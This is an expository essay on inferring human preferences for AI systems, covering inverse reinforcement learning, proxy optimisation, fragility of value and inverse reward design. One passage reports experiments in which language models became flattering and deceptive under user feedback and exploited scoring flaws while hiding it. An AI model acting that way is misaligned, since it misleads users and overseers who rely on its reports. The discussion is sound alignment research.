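Such a ranking can't run in a circle. Suppose cake ranked above fruit, fruit above the roll, and the roll above cake. Then the customer couldn't choose any of the three from a counter that had them all, because he would always prefer another one. But he does choose one. When Nadia is offered two options at a time, she takes the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over £9, and £9 over the safe bet. Offering her all three together breaks this circle. If she takes the safe bet, for example, £9 no longer ranks above it, because she could have taken £9 instead.

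Bernheim and Rangel would also set aside choices that people make because they misunderstand their options. Their example is an American visitor to London who looks left, sees an empty road and steps in front of a car coming from the right. We can call his choice an error without a theory of his inner preferences, because we know he was mistaken about the traffic.

This reply seems right, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked. An economist can rank more of them by setting aside more choices, but the more she sets aside without clear evidence of a factual mistake, the closer she comes to assuming the inner agent again. The same risk applies to a machine, which would also have the separate difficulty of often having to find the mistakes from behaviour alone.

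### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a utility function would misrepresent many people even if they never contradicted themselves. A utility function gives every outcome a single number, which implies that any two values can be traded off at some rate. They think some values may have no such rate.

Suppose the flats cost the same and Ruth cares about the garden and about being near her sister. On a scale of ten, Canal Street scores 8 for the garden and 3 for closeness, and Station Road scores 2 and 9. Then a flat in Orchard Road becomes available, scoring 8 and 6. It matches Canal Street on the garden and is closer to her sister, so she can rule out Canal Street. But it beats Station Road only on the garden. If the machine averages the scores, Orchard Road gets 7 and Station Road 5.5, and it will report that she prefers Orchard Road. If her two values have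 no common scale, she had no such preference, and the machine has made the decision for her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore recommend descriptions that allow for incomplete preferences, such as several numbers for each outcome, intervals instead of exact numbers, or CP-nets. They also argue that a rational agent can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking. It can follow preferences that are consistent within a particular task, without a single utility function for everything.

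People often trade these values against each other. Ruth will eventually sign a lease, and governments decide how much to spend on saving a life. But signing the lease doesn't show that Ruth had an exchange rate beforehand, and she might sign for a different flat next year without having changed her mind about anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are sometimes willing to put their values on one scale. They think learning a single reward function from a person is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to do this.

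Their other complaint is that a list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both prefer Station Road to Canal Street, Ruth because it's closer to her sister and Daniel because the heating bills are lower. If Ruth's sister then moves to another city, a machine that stored only the ranking will go on recommending Station Road to Ruth as well as to Daniel, though only his reason still holds.

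A defender of utility functions would answer that the machine described the flats too crudely. If the descriptions had included distance from Ruth's sister, and the machine had ranked nearer flats higher, the new address would have changed the conclusion. This works, but somebody first has to know that the sister matters, and that is most of knowing Ruth's reason. Some reasons are also hard to turn into features. If Ruth wants a landlord who treats his tenants fairly, the machine needs a way to tell what counts as fair before it can rank landlords, and her past rankings may not provide one.

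The replication of Slovic and Tversky's experiment gives this complaint some support. After the arguments, 50 of the 61 people who broke the sure-thing principle broke it in the way Allais had defended. Someone who saw only the number of violations would have thought the arguments had no effect.

### Deductions that don't need a consistent agent

Some deductions still hold even if all these critics are right, such as the one about Ruth's monthly costs. The machine needs only correct bills and a rule that Ruth still accepts when she sees what follows from it. It doesn't have to assume that she ranks everything consistently or that her values share a scale.

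Comparisons in which one option is at least as good in every respect also survive, as with Orchard Road and Canal Street. For these, the machine needs to know which respects matter and which direction is better in each, but not how to trade one off against another. Rankings that stay the same however the question is asked survive too.

Long chains are less safe if each link comes from a different conversation. Suppose each recorded ranking has a 95% chance, independent of the others, of still holding when Ruth has to choose. The chance that every link holds is then about 77% for a chain of five and less than 50% for a chain of fourteen. If a link fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the machine can no longer prove it. Ruth can avoid much of this problem by confirming the links together, with the actual flats in front of her.

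Her refusals are informative too. If her file records that she prefers Mill Lane to Canal Street and Canal Street to Station Road, but she denies preferring Mill Lane to Station Road, the machine can deduce that either one of the two entries is wrong or her preferences are not transitive. It can't deduce which, and if the critics are right, there may be no answer until she decides what to give up.

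The most exposed conclusions are those that need a common scale, like the proof that ruled out flat B for Daniel.

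## Can wants be read off behaviour?

We could narrow down what Nadia would buy next only because we assumed that she always bought the basket she liked best. People often fail to do that, and much of what they do involves no prices. Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general method of inferring wants from actions. A researcher first chooses a behavioural model, a rule that predicts what a person will do given what she wants. A computer then searches for wants that would have produced the observed actions under that rule. It represents these wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each step the person can take, much as a utility function gives a number to each outcome.

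### From actions back to wants

Suppose Daniel can travel to work by train, which takes 20 minutes and costs £4, or by bus, which takes 50 minutes and costs £2. A machine considers two hypotheses. Either he mainly wants to save time, and the train is worth 2 points more to him than the bus, or he mainly wants to save money, and the bus is worth 1 point more.

The most common behavioural model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually take the better option and make large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e<sup>βv</sup>, where *v* is its value to the person and β is how reliably they choose the better option. With β equal to 1, Daniel takes the train on 88% of mornings if he wants to save time and on 27% if he wants to save money.

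One morning he takes the train. If the machine began by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, Bayes' rule yields

P(time | train) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77.

The numerator is the probability that he wants to save time and takes the train. The denominator adds to this the probability that he wants to save money and takes the train anyway. After he has taken the train three mornings, the machine assigns a 97% probability that he wants to save time.

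But Daniel may want to save money and wrongly believe that the bus no longer runs. He would then take the train every morning. If the machine had included this as a third hypothesis, as likely at the start as the other two, this hypothesis would now be the most probable, at 59%. If it is true, a machine that left it out would grow more and more confident in a wrong one.

### Allowing for ignorance and temptation

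*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for errors caused by false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in its model of behaviour. People who discount hyperbolically give a delayed reward much less weight than an immediate one, but hardly distinguish between two distant dates. If a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, by 100 to 55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. Someone who discounts in this way plans to wait the extra day for $110, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

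The researchers distinguished naive people, who don't foresee such changes of mind, from sophisticated people, who do. In their example, Alice walks across a small map towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes just before she gets there. Beth has similar tastes and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues' program considers many possible people, each with particular beliefs about which places are open, values for each place, a degree of randomness, a rate of discounting, and a type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). The program works out how likely each person would be to take the observed walk, then applies Bayes' rule. From Alice's walk it infers that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

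The researchers then compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after seeing evidence that the walker liked the café best. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people saw one of the walks without that evidence and wrote their own explanations. The participants and the program agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, but false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation this time. For example, Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

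In the last experiment, the walker ended up getting doughnuts twice and going to the café once. The program gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café. Without time-inconsistency in the model, the program would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as random. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought she preferred the café.

That is weak support for the program, because 27 people out of 50 could easily be chance. The two percentages also measure different things, since one is a degree of confidence and the other a share of judges. Even close agreement with people wouldn't show that the program was right, because the walker was invented and there was no fact about what she wanted. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. The experiments do show that people don't simply assume that someone values most what she chooses most often.

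### The chess player who loses

The program could detect temptation only because its designers had put temptation into the model. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn without being given any assumptions about how people go wrong. Their argument begins as follows:

1. Suppose the machine already knows the person's entire policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Watching her for longer can't add anything.
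2. Her policy is the joint product of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and limitations.
3. For every reward function, some planner turns it into exactly this policy. The proof takes one line, because one can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy.
4. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all.

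Inferring wants from behaviour is like trying to identify two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. Unless something restricts one of them, the other could be any number except zero.

Suppose Nadia plays chess every Sunday and nearly always loses. All of the following explanations predict the same move in every position:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
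| Sensible | To win | She looks two moves ahead and overlooks threats |
| Reversed | To lose | She makes the moves that a weak player trying to win would make |
| Perfectly rational | To make exactly the moves she makes | She picks the move she wants most |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid exactly the moves she makes | She picks the move she wants least |
| Wanting nothing | Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that ignores her wants |

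A helper who accepted the sensible explanation would point out the threats. One who accepted the reversed explanation would teach her to lose faster, and one who thought she was perfectly rational would leave her alone.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not rule out the last three explanations in the table. Strange as they are, they are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives Nadia's policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three add very little to the policy. For the perfectly rational one, the program only has to add "one point for the move the policy makes, none for any other" and "choose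 the move with the most points".

The reversed explanation is the sensible one with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, so it is about equally simple too. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to work out even whether Nadia wants to win or to lose.

Mindermann and Armstrong also think that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the strange ones. It has to specify which of her moves are mistakes and how bad each one is, which can't be worked out from her policy alone. In an anchoring experiment they mention, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain, for example, why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture. Nobody has written down a complete sensible explanation of a person, so nobody can measure its length.

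Other versions of simplicity don't seem to help. An appendix to the longer version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), considers counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the strange explanations can also run quickly. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three strange explanations, but one could combine them, for example by supposing that Nadia wants nothing in the opening and after that wants exactly the moves she makes.

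### What the theorem leaves standing

People infer each other's wants from behaviour all the time, and their conclusions often agree, so the theorem doesn't show that such inference is hopeless. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions that come from neither observation nor a general preference for simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. For example, a chess coach makes a normative assumption when she assumes that her pupils want to win, and this rules out most of the entries in the table.

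The theorem is consistent with Nadia having wants and with a machine predicting her moves. All five explanations predict those moves perfectly, so a machine that only has to forecast them doesn't need to choose between the explanations. The difficulty arises when it tries to help her. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result that, whatever the machine then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. This is a worst-case result, so a machine with sensible assumptions might do much better.

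The simplicity results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages as unreasonable, which seems fair, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

### Differences that leave no trace

Even if the machine knows how the person's wants lead to her actions, it may be unable to identify those wants, even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions each kind of data fails to distinguish. The table gives some of its results, leaving aside steps that the person could never take.

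| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward function that leave no trace |
|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every situation |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Adding gains that later losses cancel; shifting reward between chance outcomes without changing the average |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of action | Adding gains that later losses cancel; multiplying every reward by the same positive number |
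| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with Boltzmann errors | None |

Suppose a reward one step away counts for 90% of an immediate one. If we add 9 points to Daniel's reward for entering the park and subtract 10 when he leaves one step later, the loss counts for 9 points at the moment he enters. This cancels the gain, so the change never affects whether he goes in.

In the last row, comparisons with errors are more informative than comparisons without them. If Daniel always picks the better of two options, the machine can learn which he prefers but not by how much. If he makes Boltzmann errors, it can also work out the size of the difference from how often he errs. With β equal to 1, picking one option 73% of the time implies a difference of 1 point, and 95% of the time implies a difference of 3. But this works only if his errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and Skalse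 and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely behave precisely as such models assume.

This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. If the machine only has to find the best actions in the situation where it observed the person, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied are good enough. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which the machine needs to know to choose well under uncertainty.

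The ambiguity matters more when circumstances change. Suppose Daniel's bus is late half the time. Under one reward function, arriving on time is worth 4 points to him and arriving late is worth −2. Under another, the values are reversed because arriving late lets him miss the morning meeting. The bus is worth 1 point on average under both, so if walking is worth 0, he will take the bus equally often. If the company then makes the bus perfectly punctual, he should keep taking it under the first reward function but walk under the second.

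Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the chances have changed, the data may place no limit on what the person's actions are now worth to her. The result depends on letting rewards vary with how an action turns out, as Daniel's do. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the machine had also watched Daniel on days when he knew the bus would be on time, it could have told the two reward functions apart.

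### Two customers at the gym

Hyperbolic discounting makes the ambiguity worse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym customer. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits of exercise have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. A reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its value.

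If she is naive, she buys the membership, because beforehand the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. If she were sophisticated, she would foresee that she wouldn't exercise and never join.

Another naive customer, Clara, might get 1 point of pleasure from buying a membership and lose 1 point by exercising, with no benefit from the exercise. For her, too, joining is worth 1 point more than going home, and exercising is worth 1 point less. If both women make Boltzmann errors with β = 1, each has a 73% chance of joining and, having joined, a 73% chance of going home. Even with unlimited observations and exact information about how they discount, a machine could not tell them apart.

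But Anna and Clara need different help. Once Anna has joined, she gains 14 points by exercising if nothing is discounted, so she might be grateful for a reminder. Clara would lose a point by going. Skalse and Abate prove that such ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where each episode has a definite end, if the adviser discounts the next step differently from the person. Behaviour alone is then not enough to work out what that person would do if they discounted consistently.

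### Slightly wrong models

Nobody knows exactly how a person's wants produce her behaviour, so it matters how wrong the behavioural model can be before the conclusions fail. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) develops a framework for this question. A later paper by the same pair, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the error in the inferred rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred and true rewards rank all possible ways of acting identically. At 0.5 the rankings are roughly unrelated, and at 1 they are opposite.

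In the Boltzmann model, a wrong estimate of how erratic a person is doesn't change the inferred ranking of their options. If Daniel picks the train over the bus 73% of the time, a machine that assumes β is 1 infers that he values the train 1 point more. A machine that assumes β is 2 infers half a point. Doubling β halves every inferred difference but keeps the options in the same order.

Errors about the discount rate are more dangerous. If the machine is even slightly wrong about it, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Suppose it assumes that a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as an immediate one, and the true figure is 91%. It might infer a gain of 900 points for starting a detour and a loss of 1,000 points one step later. At 90% these cancel exactly, so they fit the person's behaviour as well as having neither would. At 91% they add up to −10. Anyone who used these rewards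 with the correct discount rate might keep her away from a detour she enjoys. The same thing happens if the machine is slightly wrong about the effects of her actions, such as how often the bus is late.

Small errors in the record of her behaviour can also matter. Someone with a very faint preference for tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone with a very faint preference for coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time, so a tiny error in the recorded frequency would reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate don't find this case very worrying, because few people's wants are so faint overall. But they show that the problem remains even if one assumes substantial rewards, because most of a large reward can cancel out.

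These are again worst-case results, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee. A machine built to treat gains of 900 points as implausible would avoid the error about the detour. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the permitted reward functions in a way like this, but the restricted set must still include the true one. They conclude that researchers should use the method cautiously and check what it infers. That seems right if the aim is to find out what someone wants. If the aim is only to imitate a skilled driver, it matters much less whether the inferred rewards are the driver's own.

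*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the person already acts nearly as well as she can, and considers someone who is still learning. If Ruth moved to a new city and spent the first month taking slow buses, a standard method might infer that she likes slow buses. The paper studies learners whose average loss, compared with the best fixed strategy, shrinks towards zero, and learners who gradually settle into Boltzmann-rational behaviour. It proves guarantees for some methods of inference and shows that other guarantees are impossible. This extends the theory to people who begin badly, but only if they improve in a known way, and Ruth might never lose her habit of comparing only the rents.

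### Assumptions about psychology

One response to these results is to give the machine better assumptions about people, as Evans and colleagues did when they added temptation and ignorance to their model. Armstrong has since suggested that a short instruction might be enough, if the machine already understood human concepts. Its designers could point it to a collection of psychological research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true.

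This would rule out most of the explanations of Nadia's chess, since psychologists describe people who overlook threats, not people who always choose what they want least. But psychologists disagree about what counts as an error. The business people and students who read Savage's and Allais's arguments also disagreed about who was right. A machine that used the sure-thing principle as its standard would classify many of their choices as mistakes, while one that used Allais's view would treat the same choices as evidence of what they want. Someone has to choose the standard, because behaviour can't settle which one to use.

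The assumptions also have to be fairly exact. Knowing that people discount hyperbolically isn't enough if a small error in the discount rate can mislead the machine, and published estimates of human discount rates vary widely. Considering several behavioural models, as Evans and colleagues do, makes the machine less likely to be confidently wrong, but it also leaves more reward functions that fit the observed behaviour.

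### Looking inside the mind

The other reply is to use more than behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had that pair. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may think she will probably lose and want to charm him by letting him win.

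Her call fits both explanations, but the procedure in her head might fit only one. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 1/2, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below 1/2. Someone who could read the procedure would know whether she wanted to win or lose.

Reading wants from a brain requires knowing what its parts stand for. In the example, the program code has a variable whose name means "probability of winning", but brains have no such labels. A researcher who decides that one pattern of brain activity represents winning and another represents wanting to win has made further assumptions. These may be easier to test than assumptions about rationality, because the researcher can check whether the first pattern appears when the person sees a winning hand.

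Armstrong later proposed looking for preferences in the comparisons people make when they imagine situations. On his account, a person has internal models of parts of the world, such as which of her friends knows which secret. Within a model, she judges some states better than others. If she values honesty, she might judge it worse for a friend to believe a lie than to know the truth. These judgments are the basis for a description of her wants, even if she never acts on them.

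At any moment she has only a few such judgments in mind. Armstrong therefore considers what he calls one-step hypotheticals. A friend's question, an email or something on television might prompt her to think about a situation and judge it. The machine would estimate what she would think after each possible prompt during, say, a week. Each prompt must be brief and the first one in that period, so that the machine estimates the views she has now rather than views it has talked her into. Some prompts would raise issues that are new to her, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

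This could help with Nadia's chess. Just before a blunder, she may picture her opponent taking her queen and judge that to be bad. The sensible explanation accounts for that judgment, but under the reversed one, the judgment is another thing she gets backwards. The machine must still assume that judging something bad is evidence of not wanting it, but that is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of her errors.

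Critics discussing the proposal asked whether a prompt would reveal a preference or create one. Someone might answer the question about Neanderthals at random and later find reasons for it. Armstrong replied that he expected a bit of both. He thought the later rationalising would do no harm, because the machine only estimates the answers and doesn't ask the questions. This keeps the questions from changing Nadia, but it doesn't show that she had a view before the imagined question.

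Armstrong also expects the estimated judgments to contradict each other, depending on the wording and timing of the prompt. He thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative, though a machine would need a further rule to resolve them. Another critic doubted that the mind contains preferences at all, suggesting that the word only names patterns in what people do. If so, looking inside Nadia's mind would show how she produces her moves, but the researcher would still have to decide which parts of the process count as her wants.

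## What happens when a machine acts on a description with gaps?

Daniel's agent compared his three flats on rent, commute and size. Suppose she later learns that he weights these 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Flat A then scores 6.6 out of 10 and flat C scores 5.6, so she recommends A. Nobody has mentioned that Daniel sleeps badly or that there is a bar under flat A. For quiet, A scores 2 and C scores 9.

If quiet has a share *q* of the total weight and the other three criteria keep their relative weights, A scores 6.6(1 − *q*) + 2*q* and C scores 5.6(1 − *q*) + 9*q*. C scores 7*q* more than A on quiet and 1 − *q* less on everything else, so it is the better flat if *q* is more than one eighth. With a weight of one fifth, for example, C scores 6.28 and A scores 5.68.

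The agent reasoned validly when it concluded earlier that A was certainly the best flat for Daniel, but it wrongly assumed that her list of criteria was complete.

If quiet has one fifth of the weight, Daniel loses 0.6 points because of the gap. He could lose more if a machine searched beyond the three flats. Nobody picked those three for being noisy, but noisy flats tend to be cheap, so a machine that searches the whole city for the best score on Daniel's list will favour flats with faults that the list leaves out. A machine that could design a flat for him would do worse still, since it could always spend the money for soundproofing on extra floor space.

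### Pushing a stated objective too far

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe this problem with a mathematical model:

- A state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person's true utility increases with each of them.
- The attributes compete for shared resources. Each has a lowest possible value, and a cost function that also increases with every attribute determines which states are possible.
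- The person gives the machine a proxy, which is a stated objective used in place of the full set of wants. The proxy increases with every attribute it mentions, but it leaves at least one out.
- The machine changes the world gradually, and in the long run pushes the proxy as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about the route it takes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can total at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement as the proxy.

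Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. It might then pass through these states:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The second row is the best possible state, so a weak machine that stopped there because it could go no further would look like a success. A stronger machine continues, and between the last two rows it raises the proxy by only 0.14 while lowering true utility by 1.86, because the last small gains in revenue and engagement use up all that remains of the other two.

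Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be quite tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition under which it is one. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this. If the condition holds, then for every proxy that leaves something out, the machine eventually brings the person down to any given level of utility, however terrible, provided that a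 missing attribute can fall low enough. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floor may be high enough to prevent harm. If the website had started with 3 for everything, true utility would have risen from 12 to 14.14, and the designers would have been right to switch the machine on. The condition is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm even with such a limit.

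Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. The website in the table meets this condition. With well-being at zero, the other three attributes can total at most 17.3, and the site started at 18. This seems a better account of the danger, because one can check it against the world as it is, without imagining unlimited losses. However, both results concern the long run, and neither shows how soon the harm begins.

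*Take Goodhart Seriously* is less guarded. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, under strong optimisation, it is plausibly the default for the developer's utility to fall as the proxy rises. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

Experiments with language models show milder versions of the same effect. Neth cites work from 2023 by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who found a similar rise and fall when they trained models against a simplified measure of quality. Neth also cites two experiments from 2025. Marcus Williams and colleagues found that models trained on users' feedback became flattering and deceptive because users liked that. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models exploited flaws in how their work was scored and hid this. These experiments show that, in practice, proxies already diverge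 from what they are meant to measure. But every experiment ends at some point, so none of them can confirm the theorem's prediction for the limit.

### Correcting the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work in their model. The simplest is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. The website must then keep diversity and well-being at 6, and it can raise revenue and engagement only to 3.74 each, which brings true utility to 19.5. Any gain in the proxy now also raises true utility, though the machine no longer reaches the best state.

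Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. At a given moment, one attribute is more sensitive than another if a small amount of resources adds more utility when put into it. At the start, resources add twice as much utility through revenue as through diversity, so the proxy should mention revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally sensitive, and the designers should stop the machine because any further shift towards revenue and engagement would do harm.

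This remedy also requires the machine to work slowly enough for people to react, and to be efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute missing from the description only to increase one that is included. If people can combine both remedies, always mentioning the most and least sensitive attributes while the machine leaves the rest unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state.

But Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. To choose the most sensitive attributes, the designers would have to measure community well-being and know how much it matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. A machine that can't detect community well-being would also struggle to hold it constant.

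Neth's own suggestion is less demanding. People should use the best proxy they have, watch whether things are improving overall, and stop if they get worse. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things may get worse immediately. People may also fail to notice the decline because the harm arrives late or has several causes. And they can stop the machine only if it lets them switch it off.

### Is value fragile?

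In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that human value is fragile. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) explains this to mean that if someone changes an accurate description of human values and then optimises the world for the changed version, the result will not be valuable by the original standard. The results about missing attributes support this claim, but it also covers descriptions that mention everything and get something slightly wrong.

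Cross and colleagues give an example with two trains approaching a junction that has two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to diverting only one, depending on which, and 0 to diverting both, which causes a crash. If the machine values the crash at 1, it will divert both trains, even if its other three values are correct.

A more accurate description doesn't remove the danger. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and a description that gives the wrong value to just one of them can be enough to cause the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues prove this for whenever people regard no setting as perfect. If people regard some settings as perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, the worst outcome requires the description to be wrong about all of those settings and at least one other.

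They also consider a machine whose objective includes everything people care about but weighs those things differently than people do. For example, a machine that runs a restaurant might have an objective that includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The restaurant's owners want a compromise between the two, but if the machine gives enough weight to meals, it may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Daniel's agent could make the same mistake if it had a complete list of criteria but the wrong weights.

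The strongest objection to the fragility claim is that the proofs show only that some small errors are disastrous, not that a machine is likely to make them. Someone has to construct the wrong value for the crash on purpose, and a machine that had learned from many examples of good and bad railway management would be unlikely to rate a crash above everything else. Cross and colleagues accept this point. Their model doesn't include how likely training is to produce each possible error, which one would need to know to estimate the risk.

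Small errors in the weights can do little harm. Suppose the website's designers mention all four attributes but give revenue and engagement 20% too much weight and the other two 20% too little. The machine then sets the first two at about 5.9 and the others at about 3.9, and true utility is 19.6 out of a possible 20. Leaving out diversity and well-being reduced it to 14.1.

The claim seems well supported for omissions, which are a very common mistake, at least where the missing thing competes for resources with things on the list. For slightly wrong weights, the claim depends on which trade-offs are possible, and nobody has shown that disaster is the usual result. However, when a machine considers a million settings, a single bad error at the top of its ranking is enough to cause harm, and people can't check a million values by hand.

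### Wants in concepts that turn out to be wrong

A description can also fail because one of its concepts turns out to be mistaken. A Londoner in 1850 might ask for rooms free of miasma, the bad air that many people then blamed for cholera. Suppose a machine stores her request and later learns that miasma does not exist and that cholera spreads through contaminated water. Every room in London now meets the literal request. She would presumably want the machine to ask about the water supply, but it can work that out only if it knows why she was worried about miasma.

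The name for this problem comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. If a designer states a goal in terms of one ontology and the machine then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. In the paper's example, a machine that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined objects, it has to translate its goal before it can act on it.

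Defining the goal through the machine's own sensor readings would avoid the problem, because those readings keep their meaning when the theory changes. But the machine might then heat its thermometer instead of the region that people want to be warm.

De Blanc's method looks for the translation under which the two models best predict each other. In the test case, a machine starts with a model of a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A search through possible translations matched each end with the same end in the other model, and matched the new middle position with each of the two old inner positions at a probability of about one half. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, which is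 what most people would expect.

The result is less obvious if the machine had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions. Under the same translation, the fourth of the five positions gets a utility of 1 and the third gets about one half, so the machine would go to the fourth. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" but wrong if she meant "two steps from the left". Both descriptions referred to the same place in the old corridor, so she had no reason to distinguish them and may never have had a view on which she meant. In that case, where the machine goes depends on the translation, because her wants don't determine it.

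De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also compares only the two models' structure and predictions, which don't include the Londoner's fear of cholera unless somebody has added it.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

All these failures come from taking the stated objective as a complete description of what the person wants. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative called inverse reward design. The machine treats the stated objective as evidence about the true one, and takes into account the situation the person who wrote it had in mind.

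Suppose Daniel wrote his list when every flat on offer was in a quiet street. He would have written the same list whether or not he cares about noise, so his leaving noise out is no evidence either way. If the machine started with a probability of 1/2 that he cares, it should keep that probability when a flat above a bar comes up.

Now suppose he wrote the list after visiting both A and C, and that someone who cared about noise would have mentioned it four times out of five. His silence is now informative. The probability that he cares falls to

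(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

This can change the recommendation. If he cares about quiet and it has 30% of the weight, C scores 1.4 points higher than A. If he doesn't care, A scores 1 point higher. C has the higher expected score when the probability that he cares is above 42%. The machine should therefore recommend C in the first case and A in the second, even though the list is the same, because he wrote it in different circumstances.

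To do this, the machine needs assumptions about how people write lists, much as inverse reinforcement learning needs assumptions about how they act. If its hypotheses about Daniel include only rent, commute and size, no evidence can lead it to a fourth criterion such as noise. Its designers could add a general hypothesis that something else matters, but that would cast equal doubt on every flat.

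### Leaving the objective uncertain

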